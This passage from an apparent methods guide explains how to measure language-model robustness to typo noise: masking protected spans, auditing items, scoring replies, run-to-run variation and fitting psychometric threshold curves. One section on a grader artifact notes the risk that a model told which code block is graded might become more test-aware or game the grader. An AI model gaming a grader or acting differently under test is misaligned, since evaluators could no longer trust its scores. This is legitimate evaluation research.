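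Some robustness tests leave function names unchanged, but *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) describes a set for code generation that alters them along with docstrings and code. In one example, a model completes a function correctly under its original name but fails when the name changes. Renaming a function is valid as long as the program that checks the answer calls it by the new name.

The typo and shuffling methods of Zhuo and colleagues change only words that consist entirely of letters and have at least three of them, and they leave the instruction before each problem unchanged. This protects digits, but not words such as "half", "twice", "not" or "three". In one of their examples, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. Shuffling leaves the 2 intact but turns "half" into "hfla", which a model has to decode to reach the answer, 3.

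Their invisible characters break up numbers, for example by separating the 1 and the 2 of "12". The item is still valid because the original number is fully recoverable, so failing to read it as 12 is the model's error.

| Noise | Digits | Number words | "Half" | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MulTypo | protected | mostly protected | exposed | clean |
| Letter typos in problem text or docstrings | protected | exposed | exposed | clean |
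| Typo-Method and shuffling | protected | exposed if 3 or more letters | exposed | clean |
| Invisible characters | exposed, but recoverable | exposed, but recoverable | exposed, but recoverable | clean |

A reversible change can be applied to a whole problem without protecting any part of it. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 fixed transformations to maths problems. One writes the text in a zigzag across several lines, another prints every second line backwards, and a third replaces words with their opposites and adds definitions that reverse the change, such as "most" means "least". The original answer stays correct because the original problem can be recovered from the new text. But a fixed transformation gives only one score, so it can't replace random noise in a test that needs an accuracy curve.

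### Building and checking a mask

A mask specifies which characters in the prompt the noise may change. It has one entry for each character, which is 1 if the noise may change that character and 0 if the character is protected.

1. Mark the protected spans in the clean prompt. A program can find digits, signs and listed words, but a person should mark the names, units and quantifiers that determine the answer.
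2. Build the mask from the marked spans and store it with the item. Use the same mask for every noise family and noise level, or the curves won't be comparable.
3. Corrupt only the characters marked 1.
4. Compare every protected span with the original, byte for byte.
5. Audit a random sample of the corrupted prompts by hand.

Here is the procedure applied to the tutoring problem, with an added line that sets the output format. In the second row, each dot stands for a letter that may change.

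| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Clean | Alex tutors every day for 2 weeks and charges €12 per day. How much does she earn? Give only the final number. |
| Mask | ···· ······ every day ··· 2 weeks ··· ······· €12 per day. ··· ···· ···· ··· ····? Give only the final number. |
| 30% of unprotected letters replaced | Alqx tuhorz every day fjr 2 weeks and chbrgws €12 per day. Hox mvch dzes shk egrv? Give only the final number. |

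The answer is still 168. The mask protects "every day" and "per day" because it has to work for word deletion and word substitution as well as random letter replacement. Deletion could drop "every", and substitution could turn "per day" into "per week". A mask used only for random letter replacement could leave both phrases unprotected, because replacing letters is unlikely to turn them into a different quantity.

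The comparison in step 4 uses bytes, the numbers in which a computer stores text, because two different characters can look identical on screen. If the noise only replaces characters, the protected spans stay at their original positions and are easy to check. Insertions and deletions move them, so it's simpler to cut the prompt at the edges of the protected spans, corrupt each unprotected piece separately and rejoin the pieces.

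An item can become invalid even when the noise leaves every protected byte unchanged. If a problem mentions "2 12-dollar tickets" and the noise deletes the space, the text becomes "212-dollar tickets". The mask should also cover the characters immediately before and after each number. Noise can also create new numbers in unprotected text, as the Typo-Method does when it replaces a letter with a similar-looking digit. A program can search for new numbers and flag any corrupted word that is in a dictionary, which would catch "now" turning into "not".

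The auditor checks a random sample of prompts by hand to find invalid ones the program missed, asking of each whether a patient reader could reasonably reach an answer other than the one in the key. If none of 100 sampled prompts is invalid, the true rate of invalid prompts is probably below 3 per cent (the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval). If none of 300 is invalid, that limit falls to 1 per cent.

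Auditors shouldn't see the model's answers before checking the items. If they check only the items the model got wrong and throw out the invalid ones, accuracy can only go up. Publishing the failures separately is still useful. Tran lists all twelve answer flips from one experiment, each with the corrupted question and the model's answers before and after, so readers can judge whether each edit was fair.

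### Protection lowers the real noise level

Noise that affects only part of a text amounts to less noise overall:

effective noise level = noise level in the unprotected text × unprotected share of the text.

If 30 per cent of a prompt's characters are protected, 30 per cent noise on the rest changes 21 per cent of the whole prompt. To change 30 per cent of the whole, the generator would have to change about 43 per cent of the unprotected characters.

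In the tutoring prompt, the program replaced 12 letters. That is 29 per cent of the 41 unprotected letters, 20 per cent of the 60 letters in the problem, and 15 per cent of the 82 letters in the prompt including the format line. All three figures are correct, so a report has to state which text the percentage covers. The 15 per cent figure is the least useful, because a longer format line would lower it without making the problem easier to read.

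Generators also differ in how they handle protected text. Jain and colleagues apply the typo rate only to eligible tokens, so protecting text reduces the total number of typos. MulTypo keeps the total the same, so the unprotected words receive more typos. The table shows the effect for a 100-word text at a rate of 30 per cent, treating each word as one token.

| Protected words | Typos if the rate covers eligible words only | Typos if the rate covers all words | Typos per 100 unprotected words in that case |
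|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 20 | 24 | 30 | 37.5 |
| 40 | 18 | 30 | 50 |

This matters most when an experimenter compares kinds of tasks. With MulTypo, arithmetic could look more fragile than reading comprehension just because its problems contain more numbers. Readers could correct for this if the experimenter reported both the noise level in the unprotected text and the effective level for the whole problem.

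### Excluding damaged items instead

The alternative to a mask is to corrupt the whole prompt and exclude every item in which the noise hit a protected token. This keeps the noise uniform and needs no changes to the generator. But it skews the test toward items with fewer protected characters, because an item with m protected characters remains with probability (1 − p)^m, where p is the probability of replacing each character.

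Suppose a test has 100 problems, half with 3 digits and half with 12. A model solves 95 per cent of the short problems and 75 per cent of the long ones, and noise in the words doesn't affect it. Its accuracy curve should be flat at 85 per cent.

| Characters replaced | Problems left | Share with only 3 digits | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 50% | 85% |
| 10% | about 51 | 72% | 89% |
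| 30% | about 18 | 96% | 94% |
| 50% | about 6 | over 99% | 95% |

The model seems to improve as the noise increases, because almost all the harder problems have dropped out. With a real model, this effect would hide part of the damage and make the measured comprehension threshold too high. The results at high noise levels would also be very uncertain, because few problems would remain.

Singh and colleagues filter samples after corruption by the total amount of change, without checking protected tokens. They discard a sample if its Jaccard similarity to the original is below 0.7. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that the two versions share, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. For a text of 20 different words, they would keep a sample with three changed words (17/23, or 0.74) but discard one with four (16/24, or 0.67).

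Such a filter removes the heavily damaged texts that a threshold test needs and keeps lightly damaged ones whose meaning has changed. Replacing one word in 20 with its antonym gives a similarity of 0.90. Swapping two words gives a similarity of 1, even if the swap changes "Pam owes Pat money" to "Pat owes Pam money."

Corrupting the same problem again until its protected characters survive is better than dropping it, because the mix of problems then stays the same at every noise level. For a problem with 12 protected digits at 30 per cent noise, this takes 72 attempts on average. A mask that shields those digits from noise needs only one attempt, and it gives exactly the same distribution of texts if the generator treats each character independently.

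## Deciding whether the answer has changed

Even when the prompt is valid, the experimenter has to decide how to score the model's reply. In the earlier tutoring problem, for example, Alex charges €12 a day for two weeks, and the model might correctly answer the clean version with "168".

| Reply to the noisy prompt | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 84 | different answer, and wrong |
| She earns €168, which is €12 a day for 14 days. | correct answer, badly formatted |
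| Part of this is garbled. Does she charge by the day? | request for clarification |
| I can't help with that request. | refusal |

A program that takes the last number in each reply would read the second one as 14 and mark it wrong.

The results need separate columns for whether the answer changed and whether it was wrong. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) counts any change of option under a meaning-preserving edit as a robustness failure, even a change from a wrong answer to a right one.

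Formatting failures can be common without any noise. For *PARSE*, a master's thesis at York University, Lacalamita (2026) asked three models for exactly ten film titles and sorted a sample of the unusable replies into refusals, incomplete lists, lists with extra text, and lists with invented titles. None of Llama 3.2's replies to clean requests were unusable, but 5.9 per cent were when the request contained typos. DeepSeek-7B's rate with typos was higher, at 13.1 per cent, but it was 13.0 per cent without them.

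The choice of what to count can move the threshold a long way. Here are invented results for 100 problems at each noise level.

| Letters replaced | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in the right format | 92 | 78 | 46 | 16 | 8 |
| Correct, badly formatted | 2 | 8 | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| Wrong | 6 | 12 | 24 | 40 | 40 |
| Clarification or refusal | 0 | 2 | 16 | 36 | 50 |

The midpoint rule gives a different comprehension threshold for each way of counting.

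| What counts as a success | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Correct answers in the right format | 37.5% |
| Correct answers in any format | 44.4% |
| Correct answers in any format, leaving out requests and refusals | 48.5% |
| Correct answers in any format, plus all requests and refusals | 38.3% |

The second rule is the best default, because the test is meant to measure reading, not formatting. The third has the same flaw as excluding damaged items, because it mostly drops the problems the model couldn't read. Under the fourth, the curve never falls below 60 per cent, and its midpoint of 77 per cent is a poor measure of comprehension.

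### When asking for clarification is the right reply

Asking for clarification should count as a success when noise has removed information the model needs. *Brittlebench* (2026) treats an edit as meaning-preserving only if it leaves the correct answer unchanged and removes no information needed to reach it. Once a prompt has lost that information, a model can only ask or guess. In the baker's problem with half its letters replaced, the guess 4 × 6 − 15 happens to be right. Accuracy scoring counts that guess as correct and a clarifying question as wrong, though most users would rather be asked than given a lucky guess.

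At 10 per cent noise, asking the user to clarify the prompt counts as a failure, because the text is still legible. It is a less serious mistake than a confident wrong answer, so it makes sense to report the two separately.

People should decide which noisy prompts are legible before the model sees them. The experimenter can show each prompt to a few readers who don't have the answer key. If the model asks for clarification, that counts as a failure when most of the readers can work out the question and as a success when most can't. Some requests, such as "Do you mean her total for the two weeks?", show that the model has read the problem. The experimenter can reply "yes" to these and grade the next answer.

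I would still leave requests out of the main accuracy curve and plot a second curve that credits the justified ones.

A model that responds to every prompt with a request for clarification would score perfectly on illegible prompts, so the results should also include the share of clean prompts that get this response.

Models seem to ask for clarification less often than they should. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models recognise ambiguous questions but rarely ask about them. Its grading scheme is useful for noise tests because it records separately whether a reply refuses, asks or answers. A reply that asks a question and also guesses therefore counts as answered. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025), models sometimes responded to illegible translation instructions with a request for clarification or an error message, but they often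 translated the sentence correctly anyway. They had little need to ask, because the sentence and the names of the two languages were still clean.

### Flips without any noise

A model can change its answer when the prompt hasn't changed at all. It normally picks each token by a weighted random draw, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Suppose a model answers the clean tutoring problem with 168 in 90 per cent of runs and 182 in the other 10 per cent. Two runs then disagree with probability

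0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 per cent.

With more than two possible answers, the chance that two runs disagree is 1 − Σp², where p is the share of runs that give each answer. An experimenter who runs the clean and noisy prompts once each would therefore see the answer change on 18 per cent of problems like this one, even if the noise had no effect. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar object to such single comparisons for this reason in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025).

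Setting the temperature to 0 makes answers more repeatable, because the model should then always pick the most probable token. But as *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) explains, tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change which token is most probable, and that change then affects every later token. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which had models grade the same material repeatedly, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o-mini's flip rate from 13.3 to 2.8 per cent, but GPT-4.1-mini's only from 13.9 to 7.9 per cent. Some models, including GPT-5, don't offer the setting, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025). An experimenter who runs an open model locally can make it deterministic, but setting the temperature to 0 isn't enough.

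The simplest remedy is to run the clean prompt several times and report its flip rate next to the noisy prompt's. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that, at temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini produced distinct outputs in about 24 per cent of runs on identical prompts and 57 per cent on altered ones. Those figures count any difference in wording, so the share of changed answers was probably lower.

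Subtracting one flip rate from the other can mislead, because noise can also make a model more consistent. The table continues the example of a model that answers 168 to the clean prompt in 90 per cent of runs and 182 in the rest.

| Noisy runs that answer 168 | Clean–noisy flips | Noisy–noisy flips | Corrected difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 18% | 0 |
| 100% | 10% | 0% | 1 point |
| 70% | 34% | 42% | 4 points |
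| 30% | 66% | 42% | 36 points |

In the second row, the noise has changed the model's behaviour, but the flip rate is below the clean rate of 18 per cent. The last column corrects for this by subtracting the average of the clean–clean and noisy–noisy rates from the flip rate. The result equals ½Σ(p − q)², where p and q are the shares of clean and noisy runs that give each answer, so it is zero only when the two distributions match.

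A permutation test checks whether such a difference could be chance. Suppose nine of ten clean runs give the right answer, but only five of ten noisy runs do. The experimenter pools the 20 answers, splits them at random into two groups of ten, and repeats this many times. A gap of at least four appears in 14 per cent of the splits, so this one problem is weak evidence that the noise had any effect. Averaging the difference over many problems makes the test much more sensitive. For free-text replies, Rauba and colleagues use the same procedure on similarity scores between replies. That suits medical advice better than arithmetic, where "168" and "182" may be scored as very similar.

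Repeated runs measure randomness, but a model can also be sensitive to any edit, even a harmless one. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9 per cent of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1 per cent of its answers, and the difference was not statistically significant. In a separate analysis of two Llama models, 14 of 24 comparisons showed more change than repeated sampling would produce, but only two of those clearly showed more change than paraphrasing did. The two tests used different statistics, which may explain part of the gap. A noise test could include a paraphrase that changes about as many tokens as the typos do, to show whether typos change the answer more often than ordinary rewording does.

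To set a baseline for the film study, Lacalamita gave each model the same 200 clean requests ten times at temperature 0 and measured how much the average IMDb rating of the recommended films varied between runs.

| Model | Typical spread between clean runs | Largest shift from a grammar change | Shift from misplaced spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.033 | +0.008 | +0.031 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.024 | +0.030 | +0.628 |
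| DeepSeek-7B | 0.039 | −0.026 | +0.325 |

Misplaced spaces moved Llama's ratings by 26 times the spread between clean runs, which randomness can't plausibly explain. Small shifts are harder to judge because the spread describes a single request, while each shift is an average over up to 200. A shift smaller than the spread can therefore still be real. GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely moved, for example, but its recommendations shifted significantly towards films with more IMDb votes. The study tested only one noise level, so it can't locate a threshold, but the same comparison with clean runs would work at every point on an accuracy curve.

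### How a grader made typos look helpful

*Adding Typos Made Haiku's Accuracy Go Up* shows how a grader can reverse the apparent effect of noise. The experimenters added typos to BigCodeBench, a set of Python programming tasks, and tested several of Anthropic's Claude models. As the typo rate rose to 16 per cent, accuracy fell by 9 per cent for Opus, a large model, but rose by 22 per cent for Haiku, a small one.

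The researchers first guessed that harder text made Haiku put in more effort, as difficult fonts reportedly do for students. But replies, whose length they used as a rough measure of effort, got shorter as typos increased. Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5 both improved with typos, while small models from the Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama families did not. On two other benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA Diamond, Haiku's accuracy fell with typos. The improvement therefore depended on both Haiku and BigCodeBench.

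The experimenters found the cause of the improvement in the logs. Haiku often wrote several blocks of code in one reply, and the grader ran only the last one. As the typo rate rose, about 20 per cent of Haiku's replies switched from several blocks to a single block, which the grader always ran. When the experimenters graded every block, the improvement disappeared.

Noise can raise measured accuracy even when it makes a model's solutions worse. Suppose 60 per cent of the model's solutions to clean prompts are correct, but 40 per cent of its replies end with a usage example that the grader runs by mistake, which makes those replies fail. Measured accuracy is then 0.60 × 0.60, or 36 per cent. If noise lowers the share of correct solutions to 54 per cent but only 20 per cent of replies now end with an example, measured accuracy rises to 0.54 × 0.80, or 43 per cent.

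Adjusting the grader alone moved Haiku's score from 31 to 53 per cent. Other graders for the same benchmark use different rules. The official one takes the longest block of valid Python, and the one in Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests, takes the first. Grading every block is also imperfect, because a model that writes three attempts gets three chances to be right. It would be better to tell the model which block the grader will run, in an instruction kept free of noise. The experimenters also suggest this, but warn that it could make a model more aware of being tested or encourage it to game the grader.

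### Exact match, unit tests and model judges

Exact match compares the extracted answer with the key, character by character. It takes little compute, is repeatable and suits multiple choice, where an answer is a single letter. However, a change in format looks like a change in accuracy. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave models the same science questions under 12 differently worded templates. With a rigid method that compared the probabilities of the answer options, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 per cent, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model judged the written answers, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

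Rules can work as well as a judge if they recognise equivalent answers. For a set of maths problems, Hua and colleagues used software that treats expressions such as 1/2 and 0.5 as equal, and the results were about as stable as the judge's. They conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from grading. But their human check suggests that some of it is real. For 27 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 12 templates changed whether the answer was correct, although such changes can cancel out in the average.

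Unit tests run the model's code on sample inputs and check the outputs, so they accept any program that works, but they miss faults they don't test for. *Research Update* (2025) from METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that code that passed human-written tests still needed an average of 26 minutes of repair before a project could use it. Such faults matter less when measuring a noise threshold, as long as the tests cover the requirements that the noise could hide. If a typo garbles "ignore negative numbers" and no test includes a negative number, a model that missed the requirement will still pass.

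A model acting as judge can handle free text, unusual formats and requests for clarification. It should see the clean task, the correct answer and the reply, as it did in the study by Hua and colleagues. A judge that sees only the noisy task has to decode it too, so its mistakes would become more frequent as the noise increased, and the accuracy curve would mix the reading ability of two models. It might also misread a word in the same way as the tested model and accept the wrong answer. (Giving judges noisy text on purpose is a way to test the judges, which is a different experiment.)

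Judges sometimes change their verdicts even without noise. GPT-4.1-mini did so at a rate of 7.9 per cent at temperature 0. The experimenter should have the judge grade a sample of replies twice and have a person who doesn't know the noise level check some of its verdicts. For arithmetic, it may be enough to extract the final number with a rule and send the judge only the replies where the rule finds no number or more than one.

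## Estimating the threshold

After grading the replies, the experimenter has an accuracy figure for each noise level and uses these figures to estimate a threshold. In an example with invented results, a model answers 100 four-option multiple-choice questions, so blind guessing would score 25 per cent on average.

| Letters replaced | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 88% | 70% | 40% | 27% |

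The midpoint here is 57.5 per cent. A straight line between the results at 20 and 30 per cent noise crosses it where about 24 per cent of letters are replaced.

The line doesn't use the results at 10 and 40 per cent. Fitting a curve uses all five results and also estimates how suddenly the model fails.

### The psychometric function

Psychologists have a standard curve for this purpose, the psychometric function, which relates how often an observer responds correctly to the strength of a stimulus, such as the contrast of a pattern on a screen. Their curves usually rise, because a stronger stimulus is easier to detect. A noise test needs a falling version:

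A(e) = g + (c − g)(1 − F(e))

Here A(e) is the accuracy at noise level e, g is the guessing floor, c is clean accuracy, and F is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. F(e) is the share of the model's advantage over guessing that the noise has removed. Accuracy equals c when F is 0, g when F is 1, and the midpoint of c and g when F is one half.

A common choice for F is the logistic function:

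F(e) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(e − m) / s))

The location, m, is the comprehension threshold, the noise level at which F equals one half. The spread, s, determines the slope. At the threshold, accuracy falls by (c − g) / (4s) points for each additional point of noise.

With g at 25 and c at 90, m = 24.1 and s = 4.8 fit the example well. The curve predicts accuracies of 89.6, 86.7, 70.6, 39.7 and 27.3 per cent, all within 1.3 points of the results. At the threshold, accuracy falls by 3.4 points for each added point of noise. A second model with the same threshold but s = 1.6 would still score 85 per cent with 20 per cent of letters replaced, then drop to 27 per cent at the next level. A user who sends lightly damaged prompts would be better off with the second model.

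The usual reference for fitting such curves is a pair of papers by Wichmann and Hill. The first, *The psychometric function I* (2001), shows that assuming the observer never makes a mistake on an easy trial can badly distort the fit. In its example, an observer detects the strongest stimulus on every trial until the last, then blinks and guesses wrong. That one error cuts the slope of the fitted curve from 1.045 to 0.560 if the top of the curve is fixed at 100 per cent, but only changes it to 1.062 if the fit can lower the top slightly.

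They then simulated observers who made such errors on up to 5 per cent of trials. Fixing the top at 100 per cent moved the threshold by as much as 8 per cent of the tested range and made the slope up to 30 per cent too shallow. Collecting more data shrank the error bars but not the bias, so the true value often fell outside the 95 per cent interval.

Language models get clean tasks wrong much more often than trained observers get easy trials wrong. In the multiple-choice example, fixing the top of the curve at 100 per cent would put the midpoint at 62.5 per cent accuracy and lower the interpolated threshold from 24.2 to 22.5 per cent of letters. Wichmann and Hill let the top vary only between 94 and 100 per cent. That range suits people but would be wrong for this model, so the experimenter should estimate c from the clean runs and change any default limit in the fitting software.

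The choice of S-shaped function matters less, at least for the midpoint. In *The psychometric function II*, Wichmann and Hill compared four common functions that look almost identical when fitted to the same data. The choice of function had almost no effect on the width of the error bars at the midpoint, but it changed the width by up to a factor of two at the point where F had covered only a fifth of its rise from the guessing floor. This is a good reason to use the midpoint rather than a threshold close to that floor.

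### Curves fitted to language models

Researchers have fitted curves of this kind to language models, though often to something other than answer accuracy. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) fits one to 100,000 answers from Google's Gemma 3 12B about which of two places has more people. The curve's location, given as a population ratio, works out at about 1.24, meaning that one of the two options had to have about 1.24 times as many people as the other before the model chose it half the time. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) fitted logistic curves to how well models recover distorted words, and the fits were poor where performance never crossed 50 per cent.

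Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, used an exponential curve instead. For 18 language models, they measured how closely next-token predictions after a noisy text agreed with those after the clean text. They also tested models that represent a sentence as a list of numbers. Their formula is A·exp(−ke) + (1 − A), where e is the amount of noise, k is the rate of decline and 1 − A is the level where the curve flattens out. The curve falls fastest at the first typo because an exponential has no flat stretch at the start.

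To check that shape, Tao and colleagues replaced ke with (ke)^β, which turns the exponential into the Weibull function, one of the four that Wichmann and Hill compared. The curve is S-shaped only if β is greater than 1. For character noise they estimated β at 0.96 (95 per cent interval 0.90 to 1.02), which is consistent with a plain exponential. For deleted words they estimated it at 1.18 (1.03 to 1.33). A β above 1 implies that damage builds slowly at first and then speeds up, which contradicts their interpretation that the first few deletions do disproportionate damage.

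A model's internal predictions could start to shift with the first typo while its final answers stay the same. An exponential fit to predictions therefore isn't evidence against an S-shaped curve for accuracy. Experimenters should still plot the fitted curve over the raw results, because some data fits no standard shape. *CME-SpectrumBench* (2026), which adds noise to numerical data from physics experiments, found that scores clearly fell but followed no single formula.

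### Different rules, different thresholds

The midpoint has precedents in hearing research. *Spectral-temporal processing of naturalistic sounds in monkeys and humans*, for instance, defines its detection threshold as the point halfway between the fitted lower and upper bounds. Studies of language models have used other rules, which can produce very different thresholds from the same data. These are the thresholds for the multiple-choice example, estimated by linear interpolation.

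| Rule | Accuracy at the threshold | Letters replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points below clean accuracy | 85% | 11.7% |
| 80% of clean accuracy | 72% | 18.9% |
| Midpoint of clean accuracy and guessing floor | 57.5% | 24.2% |
| Half of clean accuracy | 45% | 28.3% |

*Psychophysical Evaluation of Deep Re-Identification Models* (2020) sets the threshold at half of clean accuracy for systems that recognise people in altered images. This equals the midpoint between clean accuracy and chance if chance accuracy is zero, which is nearly true when a system has to pick one person out of many. With four options, chance is 25 per cent, so this threshold is too low, and a model with a clean accuracy below 50 per cent could reach it only by doing worse than chance.

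*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four models on 100 grade-school maths problems, altered at five levels of severity. It defined a model's "collapse point" as the lowest level at which accuracy fell below 80 per cent of the model's accuracy on the unaltered problems. Under spelling and character noise, Microsoft's small phi4-mini collapsed at level 2, while o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini did not collapse at any level. This 80 per cent rule marks where the loss of accuracy becomes serious, which may be more useful to someone deploying a model than the midpoint is.

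But a collapse point can only be one of the noise levels tested, so it can jump a long way by chance. Interpolation avoids such jumps. In the example, accuracy at 20 per cent noise is 70 per cent, just under the cutoff of 72. If that is the model's true accuracy, the model would score 72 or more on 100 new questions about 37 per cent of the time, and the collapse point would move from 20 to 30 per cent of letters.

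Golsefid assigned severity levels more carefully. A language model generated the altered problems, and the study classified each one by the amount of change measured in the text rather than the level requested. A problem generated for level 3 but measured at level 2 counted as level 2. Without this step, the horizontal axis of the curve would show the requested noise level instead of the actual one.

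Averaging accuracy over the whole curve avoids choosing a threshold, but the average depends on the highest noise level tested. In the example, mean accuracy between 0 and 40 per cent noise is 64 per cent. If the test continued to 60 per cent and the model's accuracy were at chance from 50 per cent noise onwards, its mean would be 51 per cent.

### Why the first significant drop is a poor threshold

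The lowest noise level at which accuracy is significantly below clean accuracy depends on the number of tasks, which is a problem if that level is used as the threshold. The table assumes that the example's percentages stay the same and that each noise level uses a separate set of tasks.

| Tasks per noise level | First statistically significant drop |
|---|---|
| 20 | 30% of letters |
| 100 | 20% of letters |
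| 2,000 | 10% of letters |

Even a drop from 90 to 70 per cent could be chance with 20 tasks, while a drop from 90 to 88 per cent is just significant with 2,000 (p = 0.04). A larger test therefore makes the same model look more fragile. Using the same tasks at every noise level would detect small drops with fewer tasks, but the result would still depend on the number of tasks.

Statistical significance is also a poor guide to the size of a drop. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) marks a 10 per cent relative fall in accuracy as not significant for a small Llama model, but does not mark a fall of 6.87 per cent for GPT-5-nano that way. A fixed cutoff, such as the 5-point rule in *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of compressed prompts, is the same size of drop in a small test and a large one, but it still needs enough data. If true accuracy is 90 per cent on clean prompts and 88 per cent at the next noise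 level, tests that use a separate sample of 100 tasks for each level will show a drop of 5 points or more over a quarter of the time.

### Grid, bisection or staircase

The simplest way to collect the data is a fixed grid, in which the model answers every task at every noise level. The example needed 500 replies for its five levels. A grid from 0 to 40 per cent in steps of 2.5 points would need 1,700. But the experimenter sees the whole curve, can send all the prompts at once, and can apply any threshold rule afterwards.

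Noise levels near the threshold are the most informative about it, but easier levels are also needed. Wichmann and Hill simulated seven ways of placing six levels, with between 120 and 960 trials in total. Two of these arrangements had no level at which the observer was right at least 95 per cent of the time. They were by far the worst, with error bars on average more than twice as wide as those of the best arrangement. Easy levels help locate the top of the curve, which affects the position of the midpoint. Wichmann and Hill also concluded that 120 trials can be too few even with a sensible fit. For the multiple-choice example, a better grid would keep the clean level and the 10 and 40 per cent levels and add one at 25 per cent.

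Bisection repeatedly halves the range that contains the threshold. The experimenter first measures accuracy at 0 and 40 per cent noise, then uses the known guessing rate to calculate the midpoint.

1. At 20 per cent, accuracy is 70 per cent. This is above 57.5, so the threshold is higher.
2. At 30 per cent, accuracy is 40 per cent, so the threshold is lower.
3. At 25 per cent, accuracy would be about 55 per cent, so the threshold is lower.
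4. At 22.5 per cent, it would be about 62.5 per cent, so the threshold is between 22.5 and 25 per cent.

This search takes 600 replies, compared with 1,700 for a grid of the same fineness, but it treats each comparison as certain. At step 3 the true accuracy is only 2.5 points below the midpoint, and with 100 tasks the measured accuracy would be above the midpoint about 31 per cent of the time. The search would then continue between 25 and 30 per cent and never recheck the range it had ruled out. The final bracket therefore looks precise to 2.5 points when the real error bar is wider. Fitting a curve to all the replies, including those from the early steps, makes better use of the same data.

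An adaptive staircase raises the noise level after each correct answer and lowers it after each wrong one. The level eventually hovers around the point where the upward and downward moves balance. With equal steps, this happens at 50 per cent accuracy, which is 26.7 per cent noise in the example. Many hearing tests make the task harder only after two correct answers in a row, so they settle at 70.7 per cent accuracy, where the chance of two correct answers in a row is 50 per cent (0.707 × 0.707 ≈ 0.5). In the example that would be 19.6 per cent noise.

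A staircase with unequal steps can get very close to the midpoint between clean accuracy and the guessing floor. If the noise rises by 3 units after a correct answer and falls by 4 after a wrong one, the steps balance on average when accuracy is 4/7, or 57.1 per cent. The experimenter has to know clean accuracy and the guessing floor before choosing the step sizes. The experimenter should also draw a different task at random for each trial, because otherwise a run of easy questions could push the noise level up.

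After 100 replies to measure clean accuracy, a staircase of another 100 could at best locate the example's threshold with a standard error of about 1.5 points of noise. It needs the fewest replies of the three methods, but they have to be collected one after another, and they reveal little about the rest of the curve. *ALINE* (2025), which uses machine learning to choose the next trial, illustrates this trade-off. Its trials cluster near the threshold when the aim is to estimate threshold and slope. QUEST+, an established adaptive method, did poorly when the aim was to estimate the rates of guessing and careless errors.

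Fitting a psychometric function to every response is a better way to estimate the threshold than just averaging the noise levels at which a staircase changed direction. *Characterizing Suprathreshold Auditory Function* fits the function because the averages are less precise and prone to bias. A staircase can also level off before it reaches the threshold. In *Dynamic Computerized Tumbling-E Testing for Temporal Reliability of Human Sequential Perceptual Decisions* (2026), an eye test with 20 trials per session, the average symbol shrank quickly and then levelled off, which the paper takes as a sign of convergence. Only 0.6 per cent of 1,077 steps went back to a larger symbol. A staircase at the threshold should move in both directions, so many of these runs may have ended before they reached it.

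Adaptive methods can also choose which question to ask. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) starts with a set of questions of known difficulty and picks the one expected to reveal most about a language model's ability. A noise test could choose pairs of tasks and noise levels in the same way, but someone would first have to measure the difficulty of each pair on other models.

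### When the curve goes back up

Bisection and staircases both assume that more noise never raises accuracy. If the example's accuracy at 10 per cent noise were 50 per cent instead of 88, with everything else unchanged, the curve would cross the midpoint three times. Bisection would start at 20 per cent noise, find 70 per cent accuracy, and report a threshold of about 24 per cent without testing the dip. A staircase that started from the clean prompt with small steps would probably settle near 8 per cent. Only the grid would show all three crossings.

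Accuracy doesn't always fall steadily as noise increases. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) tested MedGemma, a medical model that reads both text and images, on 346 skin-image cases. As the researchers replaced more words in the text, accuracy rose from 80.7 to 91.3 per cent, then fell to 70.8 per cent. The sampling error of each figure is about two points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. On 256 eye-image cases, accuracy was 45.0 per cent under heavy character noise but 55.7 per cent with the text blacked out. The damaged text seems to have misled the model. The psychometric function can't describe this, because its curve never goes below the guessing floor.

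If a rise is small enough to be sampling error, the experimenter can average the neighbouring levels that are out of order and then interpolate as usual. If it is larger, the curve has no single threshold, and the report should give every crossing, or at least the lowest one with a plot.

### Thresholds for single tasks

An experimenter may also want a threshold for each task, for example to find out which answers change first. This requires nested corruption, in which each noise level keeps all the earlier damage and adds more. The program puts the unprotected letters in a random order once, chooses a replacement for each, and then makes the replacements in that order. Here is the 18-letter question from the tutoring problem.

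| Letters replaced | Text |
|---|---|
| 0 of 18 (0%) | How much does she earn? |
| 2 of 18 (11%) | How mukh does she earv? |
| 4 of 18 (22%) | Hqw mukh dows she earv? |
| 6 of 18 (33%) | Hqw mukh dows sze eprv? |

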